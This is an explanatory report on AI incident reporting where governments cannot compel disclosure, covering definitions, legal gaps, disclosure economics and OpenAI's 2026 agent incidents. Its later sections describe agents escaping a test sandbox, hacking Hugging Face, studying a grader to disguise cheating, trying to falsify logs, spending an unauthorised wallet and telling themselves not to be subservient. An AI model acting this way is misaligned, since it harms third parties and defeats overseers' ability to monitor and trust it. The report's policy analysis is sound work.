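# How governments learn about AI failures when they cannot compel companies to report them

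## What counts as an AI failure, and which governments cannot demand to hear of it?

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling a public authority or the public that an AI system has caused harm or escaped the limits people set for it. Many governments have no law requiring AI companies to do this. They learn of a failure when the company chooses to disclose it, or when an employee, a victim or an outside researcher reports it. In June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) run by the US company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No Australian AI law required OpenAI to report the breach. The company emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's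 Medicare breach* (2026).

### Hazard, near-miss and incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or breached limits set for it. A near-miss is an event that nearly caused an incident. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm.

Suppose a company tests an agent on a closed network, but a technician has left one outbound connection open. The open connection is a hazard, even if no agent ever finds it. If an agent sends a request through it and a second firewall blocks the request, that is a near-miss. The next night, the second firewall is down for maintenance, and the agent copies files from a hospital's server. This is an incident, even if the files held nothing private and the hospital never noticed.

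Official definitions draw these lines in different places. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many governments borrow, defines an AI incident by its harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the OECD's "serious AI hazard" includes any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to a serious incident. By that definition, the open connection and the dropped request could both be hazards. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts "near harm" as well as harm and could file the dropped request as an incident. Its totals (362 incidents for 2025, 233 for 2024) therefore don't show how many events a harm-based law would cover.

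Reporting laws mostly define incidents by harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), which compares the main regimes, points out that a "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act requires harm that has already happened. The copied hospital files might well not qualify. California's law is a little wider, since its "critical safety incident" includes one kind of event that can precede any injury, a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

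The US federal government has since defined AI failures by the limits that agents break. Its voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), was issued in October by NIST, NSA and CISA, the agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity. It defines a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the rules, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a criminal plants a hidden command in a web page and the agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not consider the agent's conduct the primary cause of a control incident. The rules may be implicit, so breaking one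 can count even if the company never wrote it down. An occurrence can also count without harming anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an occurrence that led to no control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

In a cybersecurity incident, by contrast, the computer system or the information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers of its own accord. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm it was meant to leave alone, may cause a control incident without any computer being hacked, and a burglar who steals data without using AI causes only a cybersecurity incident. This matters for governments that hope to rely on their existing cyber rules, because those rules commonly place the duty to report on the organisation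 that suffered the breach. In the example, that organisation is the hospital, which has noticed nothing.

### The powers a government may lack

A compulsory power is legal authority to require a report, an answer or access, with a penalty for refusal. Governments may hold some of these powers and lack others:

- A reporting duty obliges a company to come forward unasked. A government that has none can infer very little from silence, since a quiet year may mean that nothing failed or that nobody wrote in.
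- An information demand obliges a company to answer an official's questions. Any government can ask; one without this power must accept a partial answer, or a late one, or none.
- Inspection gives officials access to models, logs or premises. Where it is missing, they cannot check a company's account of an event against the company's records.
- A subpoena compels documents or testimony in an investigation, from individuals as well as firms. A government that cannot issue one cannot make a reluctant engineer talk. Even a government that can must first suspect something, because a subpoena has to ask for something in particular.
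- A penalty stands behind the rest. If refusal costs nothing, officials cannot enforce the duty, and it works as a request.

Poor drafting can also make a reporting duty unenforceable. Schwab and colleagues argue that this happens in practice when a duty lacks any one of four elements: a body to report to, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. If a duty only requires companies to report "promptly", for instance, there is no clear point at which a company has broken it.

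### Who lacks what in late 2026

Schwab and colleagues read the primary legal texts of nineteen countries and the EU, up to 30 July 2026, for rules that bear on general-purpose AI. They left out the United States and China, home of most frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). Across the twenty jurisdictions they found 27 operative provisions on reporting serious incidents, counting recommendations and some provisions that are not yet in force. Eight jurisdictions had no such provision, and France and Germany had only what EU law gives them. Of the 27, nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a specific deadline. Three have both a deadline and a consequence. Two of those are EU law, and the third governs Brazilian courts' own use of generative AI.

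None of the 27 imposes a binding duty to report a near-miss. However, Schwab and colleagues counted only duties whose triggers include serious harm, so they would have excluded a law that covered only near-misses. Two of the texts they counted come close. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models defines a near-miss but leaves the developer to judge whether the event has materially undermined its safety case. South Korea's voluntary guidance for financial firms doesn't call for that judgment and asks them to report as soon as an incident that risks becoming systemic "may occur". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a separate assessment of 24 countries, similarly found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

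The EU is the main exception. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office or face fines, and the AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself. Outside the EU, Schwab and colleagues found no developer in their sample that was already legally required to report a serious AI incident. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

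The US federal government has no counterpart to those state laws. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no general federal rule requires developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet done concrete harm. Some older laws cover certain AI incidents, though they were not written for that purpose. A company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a firm that misrepresents its product's safety, and prosecutors can use fraud and computer-crime statutes. A discovery made in testing, with no leaked data and no injured customer or investor, may trigger none of these. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of such behaviour. The agencies that defined the control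 incident in October cannot use that definition to make anyone report one.

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known government bodies for testing AI models, but it has little legal backing. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI. Two concern incident reporting, and the one aimed at developers is a non-binding template. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British rules, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The government's account of the summer's agent incidents relied on what others had volunteered and what its institute had seen. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament of cases "reported by OpenAI, Anthropic, and the AI Security Institute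 itself".

Australia's existing provisions are much like Britain's, with 45 in total and two on reporting. But on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a regulator and binding standards that would require rapid notification of incidents such as "misaligned behavior", according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The regulator could also penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to legislate in 2027 and has not yet said how large the penalties will be.

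Japan has a statute to promote AI research and use, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese instrument that covers general-purpose AI. Japan's two reporting provisions are in guidance on government purchasing. One applies to public bodies and the other to their suppliers, so neither covers an incident at a company that sells nothing to the state.

India has five reporting provisions, more than any other country in the survey, but none applies to developers. The only binding one requires online platforms to report certain offences found in the material they carry or lose a legal protection. India is also the only jurisdiction where Schwab and colleagues found officials deliberately leaving out penalties. Its national guidelines propose an incident database to which companies could report without fear of punishment, on the theory that such fear discourages reporting.

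### The four steps of a report

A government learns from a report only if someone detects the event, someone recognises it as reportable, the company discloses it, and the official who receives the report understands it. Information can be lost at each step, and the remedies differ from step to step.

Developers detect failures partly by running automated filters over their systems' inputs and outputs and reviewing logs afterwards. These filters miss many failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Harm spread thinly over many users may never appear in a developer's logs. The detection lag is the time from an event to its discovery by the company responsible, and the notification lag is the time from that discovery to the company's telling the government or those affected. In the Medicare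 case, the detection lag was up to eight weeks and the notification lag was at least four weeks.

Recognizing a failure depends on how one defines it, and definitions differ, as described above. An engineer who sees the dropped request in the log has to decide whether it was a near-miss or an ordinary error, and in most places there is no rule under which the answer matters. Developers are also both the first to see a problem and the ones who decide whether to escalate it. Near-misses are especially easy to lose at this stage because there is no victim to complain.

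Most of the compulsory powers apply to disclosure. A reporting duty with a clear trigger also helps companies recognize failures, and inspection may find events that the company itself overlooked. But a power to compel reports cannot make the recipient understand them. OpenAI's email about Medicare described a "security vulnerability" and went to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public, where it sat unread for a day and a half. Schwab and colleagues also found no instrument that requires anyone to combine reports from different developers, so if the same fault appeared in several companies' models, each report could look like an isolated incident.

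### The routes that remain

A government without compulsory powers can wait for voluntary reports, which no law or contract requires, or encourage them by collecting pledges from companies and opening a channel to receive reports. It can make reporting safer through safe harbours, which shield people from some penalty or lawsuit if they report or do research in the prescribed way, and through de-identification, which removes from a report anything that would show who made it or whom it concerns. As a customer, it can write reporting requirements into its contracts, as Japan has begun to do. It can also test models itself where developers agree. The AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents in ten of its own evaluation runs this way. Finally, it can listen to employees and consider third-party reports, which come from someone other than the company whose system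 failed, such as a victim, researcher, journalist or user.

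## Why would a company report a failure it could keep to itself?

In 1981 two economists showed that under certain conditions a company would disclose bad news about itself even if no law required it, because silence would make it look worse. AI failures rarely meet those conditions.

### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but may not lie. If a box has no label, buyers can conclude it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least six", they can conclude the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".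 Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by stating the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. If buyers treated every unlabelled box as average, the sellers with the fullest boxes would label theirs to get a better price. The average of the remaining boxes would then fall, so the sellers with the next-fullest boxes would have a reason to label theirs, and so on down to the empty box. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for any "persuasion game", where an interested party chooses which facts to show a decision-maker. One of its examples is a regulated firm dealing with its regulator.

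If the argument held for AI failures, a government would need only a law against lying. US federal law already comes close to that, because it prohibits misleading safety claims but imposes no general duty to disclose.

Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the decision-maker can detect any withholding. It also matters that the decision-maker can act on a suspicion, as Grossman's buyer does by offering less for an unlabelled box. An official who cannot inspect a company, fine it or keep its product off the market has no equivalent of a lower price, unless the government is a customer.

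### Why silence is usually safe

The argument fails when outsiders cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not damage the business itself. One answer is that investors do not know whether a manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has none.

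Suppose, in the apple example, that a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100, that half of all sellers have never counted, and that buyers cannot tell which half. Out of 100 sellers, 50 have no count to disclose, and their boxes hold 50 apples on average. A seller who has counted will stay silent if the true number is lower than what buyers assume about an unlabelled box. That cut-off is about 41 apples. Roughly 21 of the sellers who counted have fewer than that, with an average of 21, and the average over all 71 silent sellers is (50 × 50 + 21 × 21) ÷ 71, or about 41. So even buyers who reason perfectly overpay for the worst boxes, and the sellers of those boxes have no reason to disclose their counts. If only a tenth of sellers had never counted, the cut-off would fall to 24.

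AI companies can hide bad news by staying silent even more easily than these sellers can. A seller can prove that a box is full by opening it, but a company can hardly prove that it has had no failures, so well-run companies are silent too. A company can also plausibly claim that it didn't know about a failure, because companies do overlook failures for weeks. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), for example, Anthropic took from July until late September to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Rules that make companies keep logs and monitor their agents would make it harder to hide failures through silence, just as sellers can hide less when a smaller share of boxes is uncounted.

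Listeners may also trust silence too much. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which a sender held private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. They withheld more when they expected the receiver not to take silence as a sign of bad news, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Officials rarely get such feedback on AI, since they seldom find out what a silent company withheld.

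Disclosure may also harm a company, because it can help competitors, regulators or people who want to sue. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) models this harm as varying from company to company and hidden from outsiders. It shows that where very bad outcomes are common enough, silence can look so alarming that every company still discloses. The paper also fits the model to managers' earnings forecasts and finds many announcements of bad news, which older models with a fixed harm would rule out. Two companies with the same failure may therefore differ in whether they report it.

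A company that intends to report a failure may still wait. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) models a sender whose situation switches at random between good and bad, and who at some point obtains one piece of proof about it. If others can verify the proof's date, the sender shows good news at once but holds bad news until it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the sender's present situation. If a bad situation can never improve, the sender never shows the bad news. This suggests that an AI company will find it easiest to report a failure after it has fixed the fault or retired the model and can prove when it did so. Faults that nobody knows how to fix would then be the least likely to be reported, though governments probably most need to hear about them.

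### Reporting to an enforcer

A different branch of economics starts with an authority that can punish. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some of the people who cause harm. Suppose the authority catches one violator in four and imposes a fine of 100. A violation then costs the violator 25 on average. If the authority lowers the fine to 24 for anyone who confesses, violators gain by confessing, and breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves the authority the effort of detecting those who confess and reduces violators' risk by replacing an uncertain penalty with a certain one.

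A government without compulsory powers cannot offer a reduced fine for reporting, as it has no fine to reduce. But a company that has had a failure still weighs the certain harm of reporting it against the possible harm of staying silent. If it stays silent, a victim, a journalist or an employee may expose the failure, and customers, investors and courts may then punish the company.

### A worked example

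Suppose a company's agent has broken into a stranger's server. If the company reports the incident, it will lose 10 units through staff time, bad press, the risk of giving away trade secrets (which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) names as a cause of under-reporting), and legal exposure. As Hoefer points out, a candid report is useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor who wants to establish what the company knew and when. If the company keeps quiet, it has a 0.2 chance of being found out later and losing 40 units. Its expected loss from silence is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than the 10 it would lose by reporting, so it stays silent.

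The table changes one thing at a time, then turns to a near-miss.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident, no changes | 10 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Silence |
| Incident, with legal protection for reporters | 5 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Report |
| Incident, with outsiders more likely to find out | 10 | 0.4 × 40 = 16 | Report |
| Incident, with a legal duty and a fine of 60 for concealment | 10 | 0.2 × (40 + 60) = 20 | Report |
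| Near-miss, no changes | 10 | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 | Silence |
| Near-miss, with the same duty and fine | 10 | 0.02 × (40 + 60) = 2 | Silence |

Any one of the changes is enough to get the incident reported. A government that cannot compel AI companies to report can make two of them, though legal protection may need its own legislation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that firms that disclose near-misses should be protected from liability or given regulatory credit for good faith. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a British-American research group, recommends trying out safe harbours for candid early reports.

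Outsiders already put some pressure on companies to report failures. In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had made the break-in public five days earlier (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Whatever OpenAI's motives were, staying silent would have been risky with the victim investigating.

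The near-miss is a much harder case. It has no victim, and the only trace of it may be a line in the company's own logs, so the example puts the chance of discovery at 0.02. The fine of 60 therefore adds only 1.2 to the average cost of silence. Legal protection doesn't help enough either, because a report would still cost 5. Even all three changes together would fail, because if outsiders doubled the chance of discovery to 0.04, silence would cost 0.04 × 100 = 4, still less than 5. For the duty to work by itself, the fine would have to exceed 460. The example probably overstates the duty's effect, too, since a company caught hiding a near-miss is unlikely to lose as much as one caught hiding a break-in.

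The effect of a reporting duty also depends on how likely a hidden failure is to be discovered. A company that obeys the law only when it is profitable will report a failure if the cost of reporting is lower than the chance of discovery multiplied by everything it would lose if the failure were discovered. A legislature can raise the fine, but if nobody can look inside the company, discovery is unlikely and the higher fine adds little to the company's expected loss. This is a reason to pair a reporting duty with inspection, or with protection for employees who speak up.

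*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It adds that those who must report an event also have to be equipped to notice it.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led more companies to disclose environmental violations, although in the worked example a higher chance of discovery leads more of them to do so. The study compared 551 US companies that had disclosed violations under a federal policy that reduces penalties for doing so with 551 that had not used the policy and that regulators had caught. This comparison may hide an effect, because every company in the second group had already attracted enforcement. It is more troubling for governments that companies tended to use the policy to disclose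 breaches of reporting rules, such as missing paperwork, rather than more serious breaches of emissions limits or permits.

### Companies that choose not to look

The example assumes that the company knows about its failure. But a company can also decide how hard to look for failures, and it may look less hard if it would have to report what it finds. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) examines the complaint that firms audit themselves too little because they fear that others will use the findings against them. It separates the incentive to look for violations from the incentive to correct them, and shows that the conventional remedies do not solve both problems.

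The numbers above show how a duty can make this worse. Suppose the law punishes only the concealment of a known failure. A company that knows of the break-in now does best to report it and lose 10. A company that never checked has concealed nothing, so it risks only the original loss of 40, or 8 on average, and is better off than the company that knows. The other two changes make it better to know. With legal protection, a company that knows can report and lose 5, while one that doesn't know still loses 8 on average. With more watchful outsiders, the figures are 10 and 16. These figures leave out the cost of looking and the benefit of fixing a fault before it does greater damage. For a dangerous fault, that benefit could easily outweigh a difference of 2.

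Pfaff and Sanchirico propose to make the fine depend on how much effort the firm put into investigating itself. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem in AI law. If a company has to report only what turns up in a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one or none. As more companies stop looking for failures, those that know of failures can hide them more easily, because outsiders are more likely to believe that a silent company doesn't know of any.

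### Motives the sum leaves out

Companies also have reasons to report, or not to, that are hard to put a monetary value on, the most obvious being reputation. Grossman assumed that buyer and seller would never meet again, to give the seller the strongest reason to hide things. A frontier developer, however, deals with the same governments and customers year after year. If it has presented itself as careful, an exposed cover-up may hurt it far more than it would hurt a rival that made no such claim. But admitting a failure is certain to damage that image too.

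Staff can press their company to disclose a failure, and they can also disclose it themselves. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier developers signed an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A manager who thinks an engineer may go to the press should put the chance of discovery well above 0.2.

A company about to list its shares has reasons both to disclose a serious failure and to keep it quiet. Investors may sue if they learn after buying shares that the company hid the failure, but disclosing it could alarm them just before the sale. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a group of unintended actions by its models and filed for a listing. The timing is consistent with a wish to avoid such lawsuits, but it doesn't show that the listing played any part in the disclosure.

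Fear of legislation gives the industry as a whole a reason to make voluntary reporting look adequate. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, argues that near-misses generally belong in voluntary channels and that mandatory triggers drawn too broadly could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The worked example supports this only to a limited extent. A duty to report is weakest for near-misses, but companies also lose least by keeping quiet about them, so a voluntary channel would have to put almost no burden on those that report. If voluntary reporting prevents a law, every developer benefits, but only the company that reported is embarrassed. Reporting may also fail to prevent a law. Within days of Anthropic's disclosures, according to Hoefer, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately.

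Many companies may worry most that reporting a failure will draw attention they could avoid by staying silent. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones for as long as reporting remains almost entirely voluntary. When Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip, the police criticised the company for the delay.

Regulators can choose to reward companies that report their own failures. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a study of companies that reported their own legal violations, found that regulators took such reports as a sign of good self-policing and shifted enforcement away from those companies. The companies that also committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so the leniency seems to have been deserved. But a government that does not inspect AI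 companies cannot offer them this reward, because it has no inspections to reduce.

Developers also share an interest in preventing an accident that would discredit all of them, or that could spread from one company's models to another's. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "common interest risks" for risks that those who report have a shared interest in revealing. They expect reporting systems to work better for these risks, or where safe harbours or other incentives make up for the lack of a shared interest. For example, a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often works on others, so a developer that warns its rivals may get a useful warning in return. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, which are mostly dangers that any developer could face. The agreement is for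 telling one another rather than governments, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how far they use it.

A company has no such interest in revealing that it ignored a warning or left its monitoring understaffed, because the news would help its rivals and only hurt the company. Many incidents involve both kinds of information. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI volunteered a summary explaining how its agents had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and other developers could use that explanation to protect themselves. Arnold and Llerena then listed what they still wanted to know, including how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and whether it had secured the test environment adequately.

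## What have AI companies disclosed without being made to?

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August 2026, five weeks after it admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The report showed that staff had noticed agents escaping their limits as early as May. By mid-October, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them described more than twenty cases of agents doing things that nobody had authorised. All of these accounts came after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July.

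### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another. Some tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another, reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 servers there, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

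Hugging Face, whose monitoring uses language models to pick out real alarms, noticed the attack first and then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had carried out the break-in from start to finish. The company also said it had informed law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the attack and referred to an "attacker", so a police officer reading the notice would have looked for a criminal rather than a company running a test.

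OpenAI learned of the break-in from the notice as well. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. When they contacted Hugging Face, it told them it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

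In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This fairly describes the alarm on 19 July, although that alarm was about the agents' attacks on OpenAI itself. OpenAI might well have found the link to Hugging Face without help. But the victim already had a record containing an OpenAI server's name, so the prompt announcement is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do about a failure nobody else could see.

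How quickly OpenAI detected the incident depends on which event one counts. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began. But the agents had been leaving each other messages since 12 May and had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and an internal team noticed both at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents overloaded an internal service and knocked it out. Responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

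Under the US agencies' definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident in May, and some of its staff saw it almost immediately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant. An OpenAI executive could therefore have honestly assured a government in June that no agent had escaped.

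OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages. On 21 July it identified the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a more capable unreleased model, and said they had been trying to get the answers to the test. It did not mention that agents had worked together or that there had been earlier warnings. Three days later Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions by saying the company was still investigating. On 28 July OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other evaluations. It described the earlier message boards at a security conference in August and published the full chronology on 26 August.

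OpenAI called its first statement preliminary, and a quick, partial warning is useful to other companies that may face the same kind of attack. But an official who read only that statement would have thought the problem was about two weeks old, when it was ten weeks old.

### What METR could and could not examine

OpenAI also let outsiders study part of the evidence. Two staff members from METR, a research institute that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

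Earlier accounts of the attack on Hugging Face had put the number of attackers at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR counted roughly 700 agents that joined the attack and 1,200 that used the message board.

METR also corrected OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that they wanted the test's answers. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating look like honest work. OpenAI largely agreed in its August account. The motive matters when judging how dangerous the behaviour was, because an agent that studies its scorer in order to fool it is trying to deceive the people who oversee it.

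METR's most important finding for incident reporting may be that agents researched how to falsify the logs of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some false entries. The false entries it found were small experiments and easy to spot, and it saw no case of an agent successfully rewriting a log afterwards. It could not rule out such rewriting in the following week, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. Companies rely on these logs when they tell a government what an agent did, so an official who receives a report has reason to ask how the company knows its logs are intact.

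OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the training runs in May, when agents first got onto the internet, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an earlier post about how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The seven did not include other topics from METR's post: whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

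The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Almost all the evidence about the missed warnings in May and June, the part most embarrassing to OpenAI, therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The company had little reason to invent them, but it could have left things out.

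Within those limits, METR had good access. It worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. It also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The original plan was two days on site with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice and supplied a much fuller set. METR estimates that the final data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. It could not run the unreleased model that had done most of the damage, and it had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching the company's systems itself.

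OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private version quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. METR says that, apart from the redactions it flagged, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

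Three people had far too much material to read, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did over about a week in July, but it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had run its tests responsibly.

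### The wiki and OpenAI's running list

In early September, outside researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board to exchange tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI responded but did not say what it had known or when it had found out, Fortune (2026) reported.

OpenAI explained why it had treated the wiki differently from Hugging Face in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. But it had usually treated misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) as a research question to write up in publications such as system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI regarded the wiki activity as another instance of misalignment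 that it had already documented, and it was still notifying parties that its models had affected in less significant ways.

In both cases, the agents had used strangers' computers to cheat on a test. How soon anyone outside the company would hear about it depended on how OpenAI categorized it. The people who run a small wiki are unlikely to read system cards, and even if they did, they could not tell from a general description of misalignment that it had happened on their site.

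On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported evidence that OpenAI's agents had reached twelve more websites. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of web statistics showed agents requesting one campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests left one user's access key, along with the agents' queries about FBI crime data, in a public log. By then OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents had targeted other sites less seriously, but it had given details only of the attack on Hugging Face.

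OpenAI promised a disclosure framework in response to the wiki case and published it on 17 September, along with six cases. The company called its previous disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still choose not to disclose a case. By 16 October its list had grown to 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

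In one entry, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and paid from it to complete a task. OpenAI published parts of the model's reasoning, which included doubts about whether it had permission and then the conclusion that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another entry, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. Its reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. OpenAI also disclosed that the automated grader assessing the agent's work had not consistently flagged the behaviour. That disclosure is useful to a regulator because a grader that does not flag cheating can teach a model to cheat again.

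OpenAI also lists events that harmed nobody outside the company. While training one unreleased model, it found that the model had 27 times left notes telling itself not to be subservient to humans in later work. A law that defines incidents by harm would not have required OpenAI to report this. In this respect, the voluntary list is more useful than a list of harmful incidents to a government that wants early warning of how models are changing.

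However, one entry can cover many events, so the number of entries is weak evidence of the number of events. One entry covers notes in which a model told itself to conceal mistakes, which OpenAI said had happened "many" times. Another covers invented citations that go back to October 2025, and OpenAI did not say how many there were. A company that lists every event separately could therefore appear to have a worse record than OpenAI even if its models misbehaved less often.

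OpenAI did not name the government whose hospital data the agent took, and it did not immediately answer when Fortune asked. It may have told that government privately. Officials elsewhere who run similar websites cannot tell from the entry whether they need to check their own systems.

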